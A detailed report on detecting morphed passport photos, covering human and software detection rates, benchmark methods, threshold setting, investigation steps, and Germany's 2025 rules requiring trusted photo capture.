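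People did well only when the morphs were crude and they had been given advice on spotting them. Before the advice, they missed half the morphs even though the second outlines were visible. They improved once they knew what an outline meant. When Kramer and colleagues removed the outlines, advice about smooth skin and irregular hair helped very little. The 2018 volunteers had apparently learned to recognise the traces left by one method of making morphs, which doesn't help against a forger who removes those traces.

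One result from Godage and colleagues seems to contradict this explanation. People in their study caught retouched morphs about as often as the same morphs before retouching. If visible flaws help people spot morphs, the unretouched versions should have been easier to catch. But participants received only a brief introduction to the task, so many may not have known which flaws to look for. In that case, obvious flaws would have helped them no more than they helped the 2018 volunteers before the advice.

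The explanation still rests on comparing different groups of people in different experiments. A direct test would be to train people on crude morphs and then show the same people retouched ones. In 2018, Robertson and colleagues called for research into whether training carries over to other sets of morphs. They also called for research into whether it lasts, since their volunteers took the second test straight after the lesson.

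Retouching had not removed every trace of morphing from the photos. Kramer and colleagues wrote a simple program that reduced each photo to 67 numbers describing its main variations in colour. The program learned from 86 morphs and 86 genuine photos which combination of those numbers best separated the two, then classified 20 photos left out of the training. Over 100 repetitions with different photos left out, it was right 68.4% of the time, with a d′ of 1.01.

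So the pixels contained evidence that people could not see, as the idea of a perception gap predicts. The program also had one advantage, because it learned from 172 labelled photos made in the same way as its test photos. It too may have learned the flaws of one method of making morphs, though fainter ones.

### Natural talent and specialist knowledge

In the May 2026 talk, Robertson recommended choosing border staff for their talent instead of relying on training. He meant super-recognisers, the roughly 2% of people who are exceptionally good at remembering and comparing faces. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports that seven of them scored 97% on a difficult test with unmorphed photos, compared with 90% for forensic examiners and 82% for students.

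Davis, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *The super‐recogniser advantage extends to the detection of digitally manipulated faces*, found that super-recognisers were significantly better than other people at spotting altered photos, and not because they took longer. In the test, described in *Does the ‘super recogniser’ advantage extend to the detection of digitally manipulated* (Busch, Davis and colleagues, 2024), 89 super-recognisers and 92 ordinary participants had 15 seconds to compare a trusted photo with a suspect one that might be morphed, retouched or face-swapped. Busch adds in Norwegian SciTech News' *Super-recognizers* (2025) that super-recognisers were also better at recognising genuine photos, so they were not just more suspicious.

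It is less clear how much this would help an office. Ibsen, Nichols and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Face Image Manipulation Detection*, analysed the answers of 787 people, some of them super-recognisers, to the same two sets of photos. On average, they were right about 65% of the time on each set. Going by the published figures, they caught 74% of the altered photos in one set and 85% in the other, but wrongly flagged more than 40% of the genuine photos in each. The 5% who did best on one set scored up to about 8.5 percentage points above average on the other, reaching about 74%. These figures pool morphs with the other alterations, so accuracy on morphs alone could be higher or lower.

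General skill with faces only roughly predicts who will be good at spotting morphs. In the 2017 experiment, some volunteers matched ordinary faces perfectly but were very poor at detecting morphs. Davis and colleagues explained just over 20% of the variation in people's sensitivity using their face identification scores, self-rated ability and response times. An agency choosing staff for this work would therefore do better to test them on morphs.

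Ibsen and colleagues also combined people's judgments with those of a program that was right 75% of the time by itself. The best combination was right 79% of the time on one set and 85% on the other. On both sets, it wrongly flagged fewer than one in ten genuine photos, far fewer than people did, but it missed about a third of the altered ones, more than people did. It might therefore not be an improvement for an office that cares most about catching fraud.

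Knowing how forgers make morphs may help more than a general talent for faces. Godage and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which 14 people very familiar with morphing, including border control experts, scored 97% on single photos, while 42 novices scored 79%. The expert group was small, and five-sixths of the photos were morphs, so answering "morph" every time would have scored 83%. But 97% is well above that, and this result is the best evidence here that some people can learn to detect several kinds of morph.

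### From the laboratory to the passport counter

Unlike participants in most of these experiments, an officer at a real counter can look at earlier photos and other documents, ask questions, and refer a doubtful case to a colleague. A fraudulent application could also fail for reasons unrelated to the photo, which may partly explain why people found most of the known cases. Kramer and colleagues' volunteers did somewhat better with a live person than with a screen, although uneven lighting in the source photos may also have made those morphs easier to spot.

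In other ways, the laboratory makes the job easier. Experimenters usually warned people about altered photos and made such photos common, whereas an officer may go months without seeing one. Godage and colleagues note that people who know they are being tested may try harder than they do at work, or less hard because nothing depends on the answer.

The experimenters also relied heavily on equal blends, while a forger would probably use only 20% to 30% of the traveller's face. In the 2017 experiment, unwarned volunteers accepted blends containing 30% of the other person's face about as often as genuine photos. In 2018, people who had read the advice caught 65% of such blends, compared with 75% of equal ones. Miss rates measured on equal blends are therefore probably lower than they would be for a careful forger's photos.

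### Morphs from newer image generators

None of these experiments tested people on morphs made by diffusion models. Biometric Update reports that Kiran Raja, a morphing researcher at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, told the May 2026 workshop that attackers can use diffusion models to avoid the flaws of older morphs. EINSTEIN Consortium's *The Morphing Attack* (2026), from an EU-funded research project, also describes such morphs as having few visible flaws. If so, much of the existing advice about outlines and hair will be out of date. But newer methods don't always make morphs harder to spot. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people found morphs from generative adversarial networks easier to spot than traditional ones.

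The nearest evidence concerns faces that are entirely AI-generated. BBC Science Focus' *Even experts can't tell if these faces are AI-generated or not* reports a test in which ordinary participants told them from real faces 50.7% of the time and super-recognisers 57.3%. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, found that training raised super-recognisers' performance above chance. Unlike a generated face, a morph has to resemble two particular people, and an officer may have a trusted photo to compare it with. The officer may then notice that the morph is a poor likeness even when the image itself looks flawless.

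## Choosing and setting a morph detector

A morph detector is software that gives a photo a suspicion score, usually between 0 and 1, and flags the photo if the score exceeds a threshold. Some detectors examine the suspect photo alone (S-MAD), while others compare it with a trusted photo of the person presenting it (D-MAD). An agency's options depend mostly on the photos it has. It should set the threshold based on how common morphs are and how many flags its staff can investigate.

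### Looking for traces in one photo

An S-MAD detector finds the face, crops the photo around it and measures the traces that morphing tends to leave. Early detectors used statistics their designers chose, such as how often each small pattern of light and dark pixels occurs in the skin, or whether the faint noise a camera sensor adds to every picture is still intact. Most newer ones are neural networks that learn from labelled examples which patterns separate morphs from genuine photos. Both kinds then turn the measurements into a score.

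The reliance on examples is also the main weakness. Landmark morphs tend to have double edges, while image generators leave other irregularities in the fine detail, and training a network only on the first kind doesn't teach it to detect the second. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) reports that, at a false alarm rate of 1%, a detector from the University of Bologna missed 5% of the morphs made with the university's own method and at least 90% of the morphs in every other digital set tested.

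According to NIST, the best single-image detectors can identify up to 100% of morphs at a 1% false alarm rate if they were trained on morphs made with the same software. For morphs made with unfamiliar software, that share can fall well below 40%.

In *Exploring Multimodal Large Language Models for Morphing Attack Detection*, Marić, Ivanovska and Štruc (2026) compared detectors by their equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent. Guessing gives 50%. They trained three neural network designs on five collections of photos each, and the detectors averaged between 22% and 48% across many kinds of morph. One detector trained on morphs from an early GAN had an equal error rate of 0.4% on that GAN's morphs and 55% on a set of StyleGAN morphs.

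A detector called SelfMAD did much better, averaging 5.7%, although its developers trained it without any real morphs. They slightly shifted or stretched a copy of a genuine photo, blended it back into the original, and added patterned noise like that left by image generators. The network learns to distinguish these altered photos from clean ones, so it learns about blending in general and depends less on the traces of one morphing program. At 5.7%, it would still falsely flag 57,000 of every million genuine photos.

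Marić and colleagues also asked Gemma-3, a general AI model that accepts images, to examine each face in six steps and explain its findings. Without further training, the model had an equal error rate of 32%. Its explanations are easy to read, so they could persuade an officer even when the verdict is wrong.

### Comparing the photo with a trusted one

Like a face matcher, a D-MAD detector usually starts by turning each photo into a list of numbers describing the face. One common design subtracts one list from the other and passes the differences to a classifier. The classifier has learned how two genuine photos of one person usually differ, and how a person's photo differs from a morph containing that person.

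Ngan and Grother explain that differential detectors perform more consistently across morphing methods because they use identity in this way. A forger can retouch a double outline, but must keep the second person's face in the morph for the passport to work for both people.

Another differential method, called demorphing, tries to undo the blend. Suppose M is the suspect photo, L is a live photo from the border gate, the two faces are aligned, and the program subtracts a share β of the live photo:

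D = (M − βL) / (1 − β) = L + (M − L) / (1 − β)

If the photo M is genuine, it is nearly the same as the live image L, so the result D still looks like the person at the gate. If M is a morph containing a share α of the traveller, and the subtracted share β equals α, the subtraction removes the traveller and leaves the accomplice. The program then compares D with L and flags the photo if they match poorly.

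This is difficult in practice because the subtraction in the second form of the equation magnifies every difference between the two photos by 1/(1 − β), a factor of two when β is 0.5. That includes differences due to ageing or bad light, so an honest traveller with an old photo may look like a different person. The program also has to estimate β. If it uses 0.3 for an equal blend, the result is still 29% traveller.

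*Face Re-morphing* (2026) traces the method to Ferrara and colleagues and describes two later improvements. One tries several values of β and checks how the similarity score changes, and the other uses a diffusion model to reconstruct the hidden face more cleanly. The paper adds that accuracy still depends heavily on the quality of the reconstruction and the chosen settings. NIST has added a demorphing test to its evaluation. A reliable method would warn investigators about a morph and also give them a picture of the other person.

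By the same equation, a morph should be easier to expose at the border than at the passport counter. If the traveller's share is 30%, the photo differs from the traveller by 70% of the difference between the two people, but from the accomplice who applies for the passport by only 30%.

D-MAD suits border gates, which photograph every traveller, and renewals for which the agency already holds a trusted photo. It cannot help with a first application by post. An office that photographs applicants itself could compare that picture with the one they submitted, or it could simply print its own picture in the passport.

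Face recognition software that an agency already owns also offers some protection. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022), in *FRVT MORPH*, found that searching a database of earlier applicants might expose morphs at renewal with few false alarms. The search did not work for new applicants when neither contributor was in the database. They also tested a face matcher designed to resist morphs. It accepted both contributors for 4.8% of morphs, but it rejected honest people 11.2% of the time. An ordinary matcher accepted both contributors for 39% of morphs and rejected honest people 1.2% of the time.

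### How the benchmarks work

NIST has run its morph detection benchmark, now called FATE MORPH, since 2018. Developers submit finished software, and NIST runs it on photos the developers have never seen. This secrecy matters because a single-image detector can look excellent on any collection that resembles its training data.

The morphs fall into three tiers. Tier 1 contains crude morphs from websites and phone apps, tier 2 morphs from automated research methods, and tier 3 high-quality morphs, mostly finished by hand with commercial tools. For each detector, NIST's summary gives the miss rate (MACER) at a false alarm rate (BSCER) of 0.003, or 3 in 1,000. NIST staff often quote miss rates at a 1% false alarm rate. A detector's miss rate will be higher at 0.003 because its threshold is stricter.

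Measuring such a low false alarm rate takes many genuine photos. In 2020, NIST used 1,047,389 mugshots. A detector at that setting would wrongly flag about 3,100 of them. The sets of morphs were much smaller. The main handmade set had 323, so a measured miss rate of 36% has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

The Bologna Online Evaluation Platform (BOEP), run by the University of Bologna's BioLab, has the opposite balance. The largest test in BioLab's *Differential Morph Attack Detection* has 504,000 comparisons with morphs and 3,000 with only genuine photos. The published tests in *Single-image Morph Attack Detection* have between 88 and 1,096 genuine photos. With 300 genuine photos, a false alarm rate of 0.003 means about one false alarm, so BOEP's single-image tests cannot measure that rate well.

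BOEP's morphs are closer to what a forger would submit. Its larger sets include blends in which one person contributes 30%, and others that mix the colours equally but keep most of one person's face shape, which Ferrara and Franco found so effective. NIST's main results in 2020 came from equal blends wherever it knew the proportions.

The two benchmarks also present results differently. BOEP fixes the miss rate at 10%, 5% or 1% and reports the false alarm rate, while NIST fixes the false alarm rate and reports the miss rate. If a detector cannot process a photo, BOEP counts the photo as flagged. In 2020 NIST left such photos out of the error rates and listed them separately. One differential detector failed to process 65% of the handmade morphs, but a buyer who looked only at its miss rate would not have known.

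A detector's error rates do not show whether the morphs in the test would have fooled a border gate. The standard ISO/IEC 20059, published by ISO (2025), includes a way to measure this, called morphing attack potential. The tester tries each morph against several face matchers, using several fresh photos of each contributor, and fills in a table:

MAP(r, c) = share of morphs for which at least c matchers accept at least r photos of each contributor

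In Busch's example with four matchers and five photos, 85% and 28% would be opposite corners of this table. BOEP applies the same idea in its "hard" sets, which contain only morphs that three commercial matchers accepted for both people, using four or ten photos of each. If a detector fails on these sets, the morphs it does catch may mostly be ones the gate would have rejected anyway.

### What the published figures mean

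In NIST's 2020 results, single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs at a 1% false alarm rate. Differential detectors also missed nearly all morphs at that rate, but the best missed 16% or less at a 10% rate. The table combines results from the later slides by Ngan and colleagues with the result for a leading system that Biometric Update reported in May 2026.

| Date | Morphs | Detector | Missed at 1% false alarms |
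|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Handmade, high quality | Best of both types | 100% |
| September 2021 | Same set | Best, single-image | 98.5% |
| November 2022 | Same set | Best, differential | 35.7% |
| May 2026 | Set not specified | A leading differential system | About 28% |

Most of the improvement came in a single year, from one differential detector by the German company secunet. Progress since then looks slower. The 2022 detector caught 64% to 91% of morphs, depending on the set. In August 2025, NIST said that the best differential detectors caught 72% to 90%. The 72% quoted in May 2026 may therefore describe a difficult set of morphs, not an average. secunet reports that in NIST's tests its detector caught 82% of handmade morphs, with a false alarm rate of about 1%.

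The 88% miss rate from 2020 is for single-image detectors and the later 28% is for a differential one, so it would be misleading to treat the difference as the improvement since 2020. An office that has only the submitted photo has gained much less.

A low error rate is of little use to a buyer who doesn't also know where the morphs and genuine photos came from and what the false alarm rate was. People sometimes credit the best systems with error rates near 2% on low-quality morphs. That could be true of crude morphs from familiar software without contradicting the 72%, but it could also reflect a lenient test. In 2020, one differential detector missed 2% of a set of automated morphs and wrongly flagged 2% of the genuine photos used to make them. At the same threshold, it flagged 38% of NIST's million mugshots. When the threshold was raised so that it flagged only 1% of the mugshots, it missed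 practically every morph.

### Prints, compression, ageing and new generators

Printing a photo and scanning it hides some traces of morphing and adds marks from the ink, paper and scanner. Neddo, Blasingame and Liu (2024), in *The Impact of Print-Scanning in Heterogeneous Morph Evaluation Scenarios*, trained a single-image detector on digital landmark morphs. At a 1% false alarm rate, it missed none of the digital morphs. When they printed and scanned both the morphs and the genuine photos, it missed 70.7% of the morphs.

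Training on digital and scanned photos together brought this back to zero. But the team used one printer and one scanner, whereas a passport office receives prints from thousands of shops and homes. In NIST's 2020 test, most detectors flagged the majority of scanned photos, whether or not they were morphs.

The added training made the detector worse at catching digital diffusion morphs. At a 1% false alarm rate, the detector trained only on digital photos missed 55.6% of them, while the one trained on both digital and scanned photos missed 91.7%. For scanned diffusion morphs, the miss rate fell from 50.2% to 7.3%. An agency that retrains a detector to correct one weakness therefore has to repeat all the other tests.

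Diffusion morphs also vary in how hard they are to detect. In the tests by Marić and colleagues, Gemma-3 without further training had an equal error rate of 6% on one collection and 36% on another. Biometric Update reports that NIST has recently added two diffusion methods to its test, so older scores may be a poor guide to how well a detector handles them. A differential detector should be less vulnerable to a new generator, because any useful morph must still resemble two people.

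Compression, which shrinks an image file by discarding detail, helps forgers less. Marriott (2025), in *Robustness of Morphing Attack Detection to Compression*, tested an S-MAD detector from IDEMIA on small face crops. Light compression did not make the detector miss more morphs. Heavy compression made it flag more genuine photos, and the effect on detecting morphs depended on the file format. Marriott recommends keeping such crops above about 20 kilobytes. At 1.1 kilobytes, small enough to store in a QR code, a face may still be recognisable, but morph detection is unreliable even after retraining. He advises using such codes only for securely captured photos.

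Image resolution can also change a detector's error rates at a given threshold. In NIST's 2020 tests, some single-image detectors gave fewer false alarms on higher-resolution photos but missed more morphs at the same threshold. An agency that switches from small scans to large digital files should therefore measure both error rates again.

The live photo is a common source of error for differential detectors. In *Impact and Mitigation of Quality Degradation for Differential Morphing Attack Detection*, Schlett, Rathgeb and colleagues (2025) artificially blurred, overexposed or underexposed live photos. The detector caught slightly more morphs but wrongly flagged many more genuine photos. They then trained a small program to choose a threshold based on the live photo's measured quality. With motion blur, this raised the share of correct decisions in the worst case from 65.7% to 83.0%. A gate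 could also prompt the traveller to stand still for another picture.

The passport photo may be ten years old, and nobody can retake it. Ngan and Grother warn that ageing, injury and plastic surgery can affect a differential score. An agency therefore needs to know its detector's false alarm rate for old passports as well as the average rate, or it may send older documents for investigation far more often than new ones.

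### Setting the threshold

Suppose an agency receives one million applications and has a detector that catches 72% of morphs at a false alarm rate of 1%. This assumes a trusted photo for every applicant, since the 72% comes from a differential system. If p is the prevalence of morphs, h the share of morphs caught and f the false alarm rate, then

share of flags that are correct = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

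| | 100 morphs in a million | 10,000 morphs in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Morphs caught | 72 | 7,200 |
| Morphs missed | 28 | 2,800 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,900 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.7% | 42% |

Both columns use the same detector and threshold. With 100 morphs, about one in every 140 flagged photos is a morph, compared with more than one in three when there are 10,000. Half of the flags would be correct if about 1.4% of all photos were morphs.

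The agency cannot tell from the number of flags which column it is in. Even if the false alarm rate is exactly 1%, chance alone typically moves the number of false alarms up or down by about 100, more than the 72 flags that the rarer morphs add. Mei Ngan has suggested running detectors "behind the scenes" and investigating later whether the flagged photos were morphs. If the agency thoroughly investigates a random sample of the flags, it can begin to estimate how common morphs are without delaying applicants.

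The agency can also use secunet's figures to estimate how many false alarms a lower threshold would add for each extra morph caught. The company reports catching 94% of handmade morphs at about 4% false alarms, and 82% at about 1%. With 100 morphs in a million applications, the lower threshold would catch 12 more and add about 30,000 false alarms, or 2,500 for each extra morph. With 10,000 morphs, it would add about 25 for each extra morph. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if stopping one fraud justifies that many needless investigations.

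Raising the threshold leaves fewer alarms to check, but it can make the detector useless. The 2022 secunet detector missed 9% to 36% of morphs at a false alarm rate of 1%. At 0.1% it missed all of them, so it would not have helped an agency that could handle only 1,000 false alarms per million applications.

Ngan and Grother advise a passport office to start from the number of flags its staff can investigate each day. The roughly 10,000 false alarms in the example come to about 40 per working day. For remote applications, they suggest a lower threshold where flagged applicants can easily go to an office for a new photo. Someone flagged by mistake then has to make a trip, but nobody has to prove that the first photo was a morph.

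At an automated border gate, the detector's false alarms add to the face matcher's mistaken rejections. Ngan and Grother suggest making the matcher slightly less strict to compensate, although this lets through more ordinary impostors. They also suggest skipping morph detection for passports from countries that photograph applicants in person. The gate would also need to check the issue date, because passports issued before a country adopted that practice can stay in use for years.

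### Investigating a flagged photo

When a single-image detector flags a photo, Ngan and Grother tell the examiner to look first for visible traces around the irises, nostrils, lips and eyebrows. Anatomically impossible features would be strong evidence of morphing, but a clean-looking photo proves little, since people often miss retouched morphs. If the applicant sent a digital file, the examiner next reads its metadata, which may record the date, place, camera and editing software. Finding the name of a morphing program there would be very strong evidence, but its absence does not clear the photo, because a careful forger will have removed it.

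At a renewal, the next step is to retrieve every earlier photo filed under the claimed identity and compare each with the new one, using D-MAD, an ordinary face matcher and human examination. These comparisons test whether the photos show the same person, so they can correct a single-image detector that has mistaken scanner marks for morphing. They are less reliable if the applicant also supplied the earlier photos. Two people who obtained a passport with a morph could submit a similar morph at renewal, and the old and new photos would match.

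The examiner can then search the whole database for similar faces. A genuine renewal photo should return the applicant's earlier photos with very high scores, while a morph's scores should be high but noticeably lower. If both contributors to a morph are on file, the results may also include the second person, and this is the only step in the procedure that might identify them.

Finally, the office rejects the application, keeps the file as evidence and asks for a new trusted photo, taken at an approved site if possible. If the office did this after every flag, it would reject about 10,000 honest applicants in the example above. In a separate example, Ngan and Grother reserve this response for cases where several checks consistently point to a morph. A new trusted photo keeps a morph out of the passport even if the examiner never learns whether the first photo was a morph.

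The procedure after a differential flag assumes that the traveller is present:

| Step | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Send the traveller to secondary inspection | More time and specialist staff |
| Look for visible traces in the passport photo | Direct evidence of editing, if any traces remain |
| Compare scars, moles and ears in the two photos | Specific differences the traveller can be asked to explain, such as a scar that surgery removed |
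| Run S-MAD on the passport photo | Evidence that does not depend on the live photo |
| Take a new, high-quality live photo | A comparison without blur or bad lighting |
| Run D-MAD with the new photo, and again with the first | A sign of whether a poor live photo caused the flag; repeating the first test rules out a difference in software versions |
| Compare all three photos with a face matcher | A check on whether the passport photo is an unusually poor match for its age |

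In the last step, the two live photos should match each other best, because they were taken on the same day. The passport photo should match the new live photo better than the hurried one from the gate. If the score between the passport photo and the new photo is still far below the usual range for two photos of one person, and the passport is much less than ten years old, ageing is a weak explanation and a morph is more likely. The examiner needs to know the usual range for the agency's own cameras and travellers, since scores from a laboratory test may not apply.

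Some passports also store fingerprints or iris images, which officials often collect in person. Ngan and Grother recommend checking these against the traveller where possible. If the accomplice gave the stored fingerprints, the traveller's will not match them, however good the morph is.

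## Controlling where the passport photo comes from

A passport office that photographs applicants itself does not need to recognise a morph, because the accomplice has to sit in front of the office's camera, which records only the accomplice's face. Trusted capture means taking the photo under conditions the authority controls, and officials call it live enrolment when it happens in person before a member of staff. Trusted capture gives the office the photo's provenance, a verifiable record of where the photo came from and what anyone has done to it.

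Other frauds would remain possible. The accomplice could lend the passport to a lookalike, who would have to get through the border gate without a blended photo. Someone who applied with stolen papers would get a passport with their own authentic photo and another person's name.

### Levels of trust

Ngan and Grother rank taking the photo in front of a trusted attendant first. Because applicants may have to travel far for this, they suggest authorising trained and vetted photographers at places such as town halls and post offices to send photos directly to the passport agency. They also list certified photographers among their less trusted options, along with secured booths and phone apps. The difference between the two groups of photographers seems to be how closely the agency supervises them.

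The table orders those less trusted options by how much control the applicant has over the equipment, but the guide doesn't rank them against one another.

| Who takes the photo | Main protection | Attack that remains |
|---|---|---|
| An official or trusted attendant | The attendant sees the applicant, and the photo stays inside the agency's system | Bribing or deceiving the attendant, or tampering with the equipment |
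| A certified photographer who sends the photo directly | The applicant never handles the file | A dishonest photographer sends a morph, or someone takes over a photographer's account |
| An unattended secured booth | The booth accepts no outside files and encrypts what it sends | Holding a tablet that displays a morph up to the camera |
| A secured phone app | The app looks for signs of a fake image | Showing the camera a morph, or feeding the app a file in place of the camera's picture |
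| The applicant, who uploads a file | None before the photo arrives | Uploading a morph |

Ngan and Grother trust an unattended booth only if the booth's software can detect a presentation attack, in which someone shows the camera a picture instead of a face. A phone is harder to secure because the applicant owns it and can also try an injection attack, which replaces the camera's output with a prepared file. The Australian visa pictures that came from emulators probably reached the department this way. With ordinary uploads, the office has to rely on its staff and its morph detector.

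### Germany's compromise

The German interior ministry's first draft of a new law, from December 2019, would have required every applicant to have the photo taken in front of a passport office employee. *Laws against morphing* (2020) reports that the plan involved 11,000 self-service kiosks in about 5,500 offices, at a cost of 177 million euros.

Photographers' associations objected through the BVDW, a digital industry body. Its *Stellungnahme des Bundesverbands Digitale Wirtschaft e.V. zum Referentenentwurf* argues that the plan threatened livelihoods and that someone could tamper with the kiosks during manufacture, delivery or use. Instead, the BVDW proposed a certified connection between photographers and passport offices. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) had tested such a connection in 2014 with 500 people in Cologne and Göttingen. The connection would stop an applicant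 from swapping the photo on the way to the office, but it would not stop a photographer from sending a morph.

A chamber of commerce also objected to the cost. IHK's *Pläne zur Passbildsicherheit bedrohen Fotografengeschäft* put maintenance at 12 million euros a year and supervision at 73,000 staff hours or more. Germany issues roughly 14 million identity documents each year, so 73,000 hours would allow less than 20 seconds of supervision per document, and the actual time needed would probably have been higher.

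In June 2020 the cabinet backed a compromise, as Reuters' *Germany bans digital doppelganger passport photos* (2020) reported. Applicants could have the photo taken at the office or by a private provider, who would send it over a secure connection. According to the bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Sicherheit im Pass-, Ausweis- und ausländerrechtlichen Dokumentenwesen* (2020), the government had considered taking all photos in offices for the highest possible security but rejected this because of the economic effect on photo shops.

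The compromise was not expected to save much. The bill estimated that equipping nearly all offices would cost 171 million euros over five years, which the government planned to recover through a fee of 6 euros per office photo. The bill's second reason for reform was that in some municipalities, up to 60% of the photos applicants submitted broke the biometric rules, and officials had accepted them anyway. Those officials either did not notice or ignored defects far more obvious than a good morph.

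At a Bundestag hearing that October (*Wortprotokoll der 103. Sitzung*, 2020), Christoph Busch called live enrolment clearly preferable because the photographers' route might leave ways to introduce morphs. Roland Appel, a consultant who spoke up for private kiosk suppliers, agreed that office photos would be safest and called the bill inconsistent for allowing both routes. Georg Borges, a law professor, warned that if photographers needed independent certification, someone who took a thousand passport photos a year could hardly afford it. Strict vetting would make the photographers' route safer but could leave few photographers able to offer it.

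The witnesses also disagreed about the plan to make Bundesdruckerei, the state-owned company that prints German passports, the only supplier of office cameras. Busch thought a single supplier would simplify updates and maintenance but would not make the photos more secure. In his view, security depended on certifying every device and switching off any that had an unrepaired flaw.

### The new rules in practice

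The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, passed the act in November 2020, and the photo rules took effect on 1 May 2025. According to Stockstadt's *Gesetzesänderung für Passfotos ab 1. Mai 2025* (2025), a municipal notice, offices can no longer accept photos made at home, with phone apps or in booths outside their premises.

*Deployment of live enrollment of facial images in Germany* (ICAO, 2025), an interior ministry presentation, describes the private route. A registered photographer logs in with an electronic identity card, uploads the encrypted photo to a BSI-certified cloud service, and gives the applicant a square barcode. The passport office scans the barcode to retrieve the photo, so the applicant never has a chance to alter the file.

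More than 3,200 photo businesses had registered by the time the rules took effect, according to heise online's *Digital photos only*. The entry requirements appear modest, since alfo-passbild, an operator of the photo cloud, says in *Photographer information* that its service is open to all photographers who can show that they qualify as service providers. That falls short of the training and vetting Ngan and Grother recommend for photographers who stand in for officials. Registration does deter manipulation, because investigators can trace a manipulated photo to the business that sent it, a benefit the interior ministry claims in its *Häufig gestellte Fragen zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Sicherheit*. But they can trace it only after someone has discovered the manipulation.

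Fraunhofer IGD's *Digital Passport Photos Offer Better Protection* warns that even certified digital processes can fail if officials make mistakes or service providers are untrustworthy. Fraunhofer IGD is a research institute that develops morph detection software, so it has an interest in the problem. Its point about providers is still sound, because encryption protects a photo only once the photographer uploads it. If the photographer uploads a morph, the office receives it intact.

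Applicants who have their photo taken at the office usually use PointID, Bundesdruckerei's photo terminal. According to Biometric Update, it records a one-second video of up to 30 images and selects the best. It also replaces the room behind the applicant with a plain, bright background, according to Bundesdruckerei's *PointID Produktblatt* (2025). Software therefore edits even official photos, so a useful provenance record has to distinguish permitted changes from forbidden ones.

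Offices could still accept paper photos in exceptional cases until 31 July 2025. Berlin's immigration office, the Landesamt für Einwanderung, stopped taking them for most documents on 14 July, according to its *Digitale Fotos für Aufenthaltsdokumente* (2025). It still asked for them from refugees from Ukraine who needed a residence permit in their passport, asylum seekers applying for permission to stay, and people whose deportation the authorities had suspended.

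The ministry's presentation also describes a difficult rollout. The first terminals arrived late and were not good enough, so the ministry had to ask the manufacturer for improvements. The ministry had no central list of offices, so it estimated how many terminals each municipality needed from the number of documents issued there. This worked badly in places with few applications but many workstations. A 2023 pilot covered eight municipalities, but a full-scale trial would have needed 32 authorities. Some municipalities had no IT staff of their own.

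Staff must be able to see the terminals at all times, so many offices could not put them in the lobbies and waiting rooms that had space, according to Stefan Pahmeier of Speed Biometrics, a rival supplier, as reported by Biometric Update. The rule helps security because an applicant holding up a tablet in view of the counter is much more likely to attract attention.

By October 2025, Bundesdruckerei had installed PointID at about 5,500 locations. The ministry expected some 9,000 terminals by the end of that year. It also expected well over 90% of the relevant authorities to offer office photos eventually. For applications in August 2025, offices captured roughly half the photos on site, the same share the bill had assumed. The rest came from digital cameras, scans or the cloud. Biometric Update gives no separate figure for scans, so it is unclear how often offices still digitised prints after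 the transition period.

The ministry had promised that the new system would significantly simplify applications. A 2025 federal regulation, printed by the Bundestag, describes more work per application and a need for extra staff training. It attributes this to several changes made around the same time, including postal delivery of identity cards, so the photo rules were only part of the cause.

### Other countries and the search for a common rule

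Bundesdruckerei told the 2020 hearing that Sweden, Denmark, Slovakia and Portugal took application photos only in government or police offices. Busch named Sweden and Norway as Europe's pioneers of live enrolment. These examples show that the approach is not impractical in general, but they do not show what it would cost in a country with 6,000 passport offices.

Finland was working on a version that kept private photographers. *Face Image Morphing* (Busch, 2023) describes a plan for the studio to sign the picture digitally and send it to the passport office. A digital signature reveals any change made after signing, so it protects the photo in transit much as Germany's encrypted cloud does, but it cannot show whether the picture had already been manipulated when the studio signed it.

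Bundesdruckerei also said that many countries in Asia and North America without a population register had started letting applicants upload their own photos. Agencies there compare the upload with pictures in central databases or on social networks. This would catch a photo of a stranger, but a morph made mostly from the applicant's face could pass. These descriptions date from 2020, and countries may have changed their rules since. Uploads were still common enough in August 2025 that Ngan and Grother gave separate advice to agencies that accept them.

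According to the BMI, the EU's 2019 regulation on identity cards recommended taking the photo at the issuing office (live enrolment) but did not require it, so Germany could keep letting photographers take the photos. Busch told the Bundestag committee that every EU country should adopt live enrolment.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets passport standards, has regularly discussed morphing in one of its working groups. Its main recent change is a new format for storing biometric data in passports. Border systems were supposed to be able to read the format by 1 January 2026, but countries don't have to issue passports in it until 2030.

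The new format has a field for image quality, which could help a border guard decide how far to rely on the photo. But in Biometric Update's *Better policy, not just innovation, will protect against biometric morph attacks*, Ricardo Neisse of Frontex says that while building a travel app, the agency found that even EU member states hesitated to trust its quality assessment. Countries would probably also hesitate to trust a field stating that an official took the photo, since they would have to trust the issuing country's offices as well as its signature.

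### Passports already in circulation

A change in issuance leaves existing passports untouched. Suppose a country issues the same number of ten-year passports every year and switches to trusted capture on a single day. After t years,

share of valid passports with an old-style photo = 1 − t/10

By this estimate, about 84% of German passports would still have a photo taken under the old rules in December 2026, 19 months after the change. The true share is probably lower, because some offices already took photos themselves before 2025 and some passports are valid for less than ten years. Still, a morphed photo in a ten-year passport issued in April 2025 could remain in use until April 2035.

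Busch told the committee that comparing fingerprints was the only certain way to tie such a passport to one person. EU passports already contain two prints. In 2020 border officers did not routinely check them, and Busch proposed checking them when a morph detector or something else raised suspicion. This would work immediately for passports already issued, without recalling them.

At the same hearing, Digitalcourage, a German digital rights group, opposed compulsory fingerprints in identity cards. It called them disproportionate and warned that people cannot replace their fingerprints if someone steals the data. Responding to similar concerns, Busch said that the prints stay in the document, under the holder's control, and that a special access system protects them from unauthorised readers. His proposal relies on that protection lasting as long as the passport.

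### Fraud that moves elsewhere

Borges asked the committee why a foreign terrorist would bother to get a German passport with a morphed photo when a foreign passport might serve just as well. Busch argued in his written statement that even live enrolment throughout the EU would leave morphs in passports from other countries. Border authorities have to accept many of those passports, so he wanted better morph detection alongside live enrolment.

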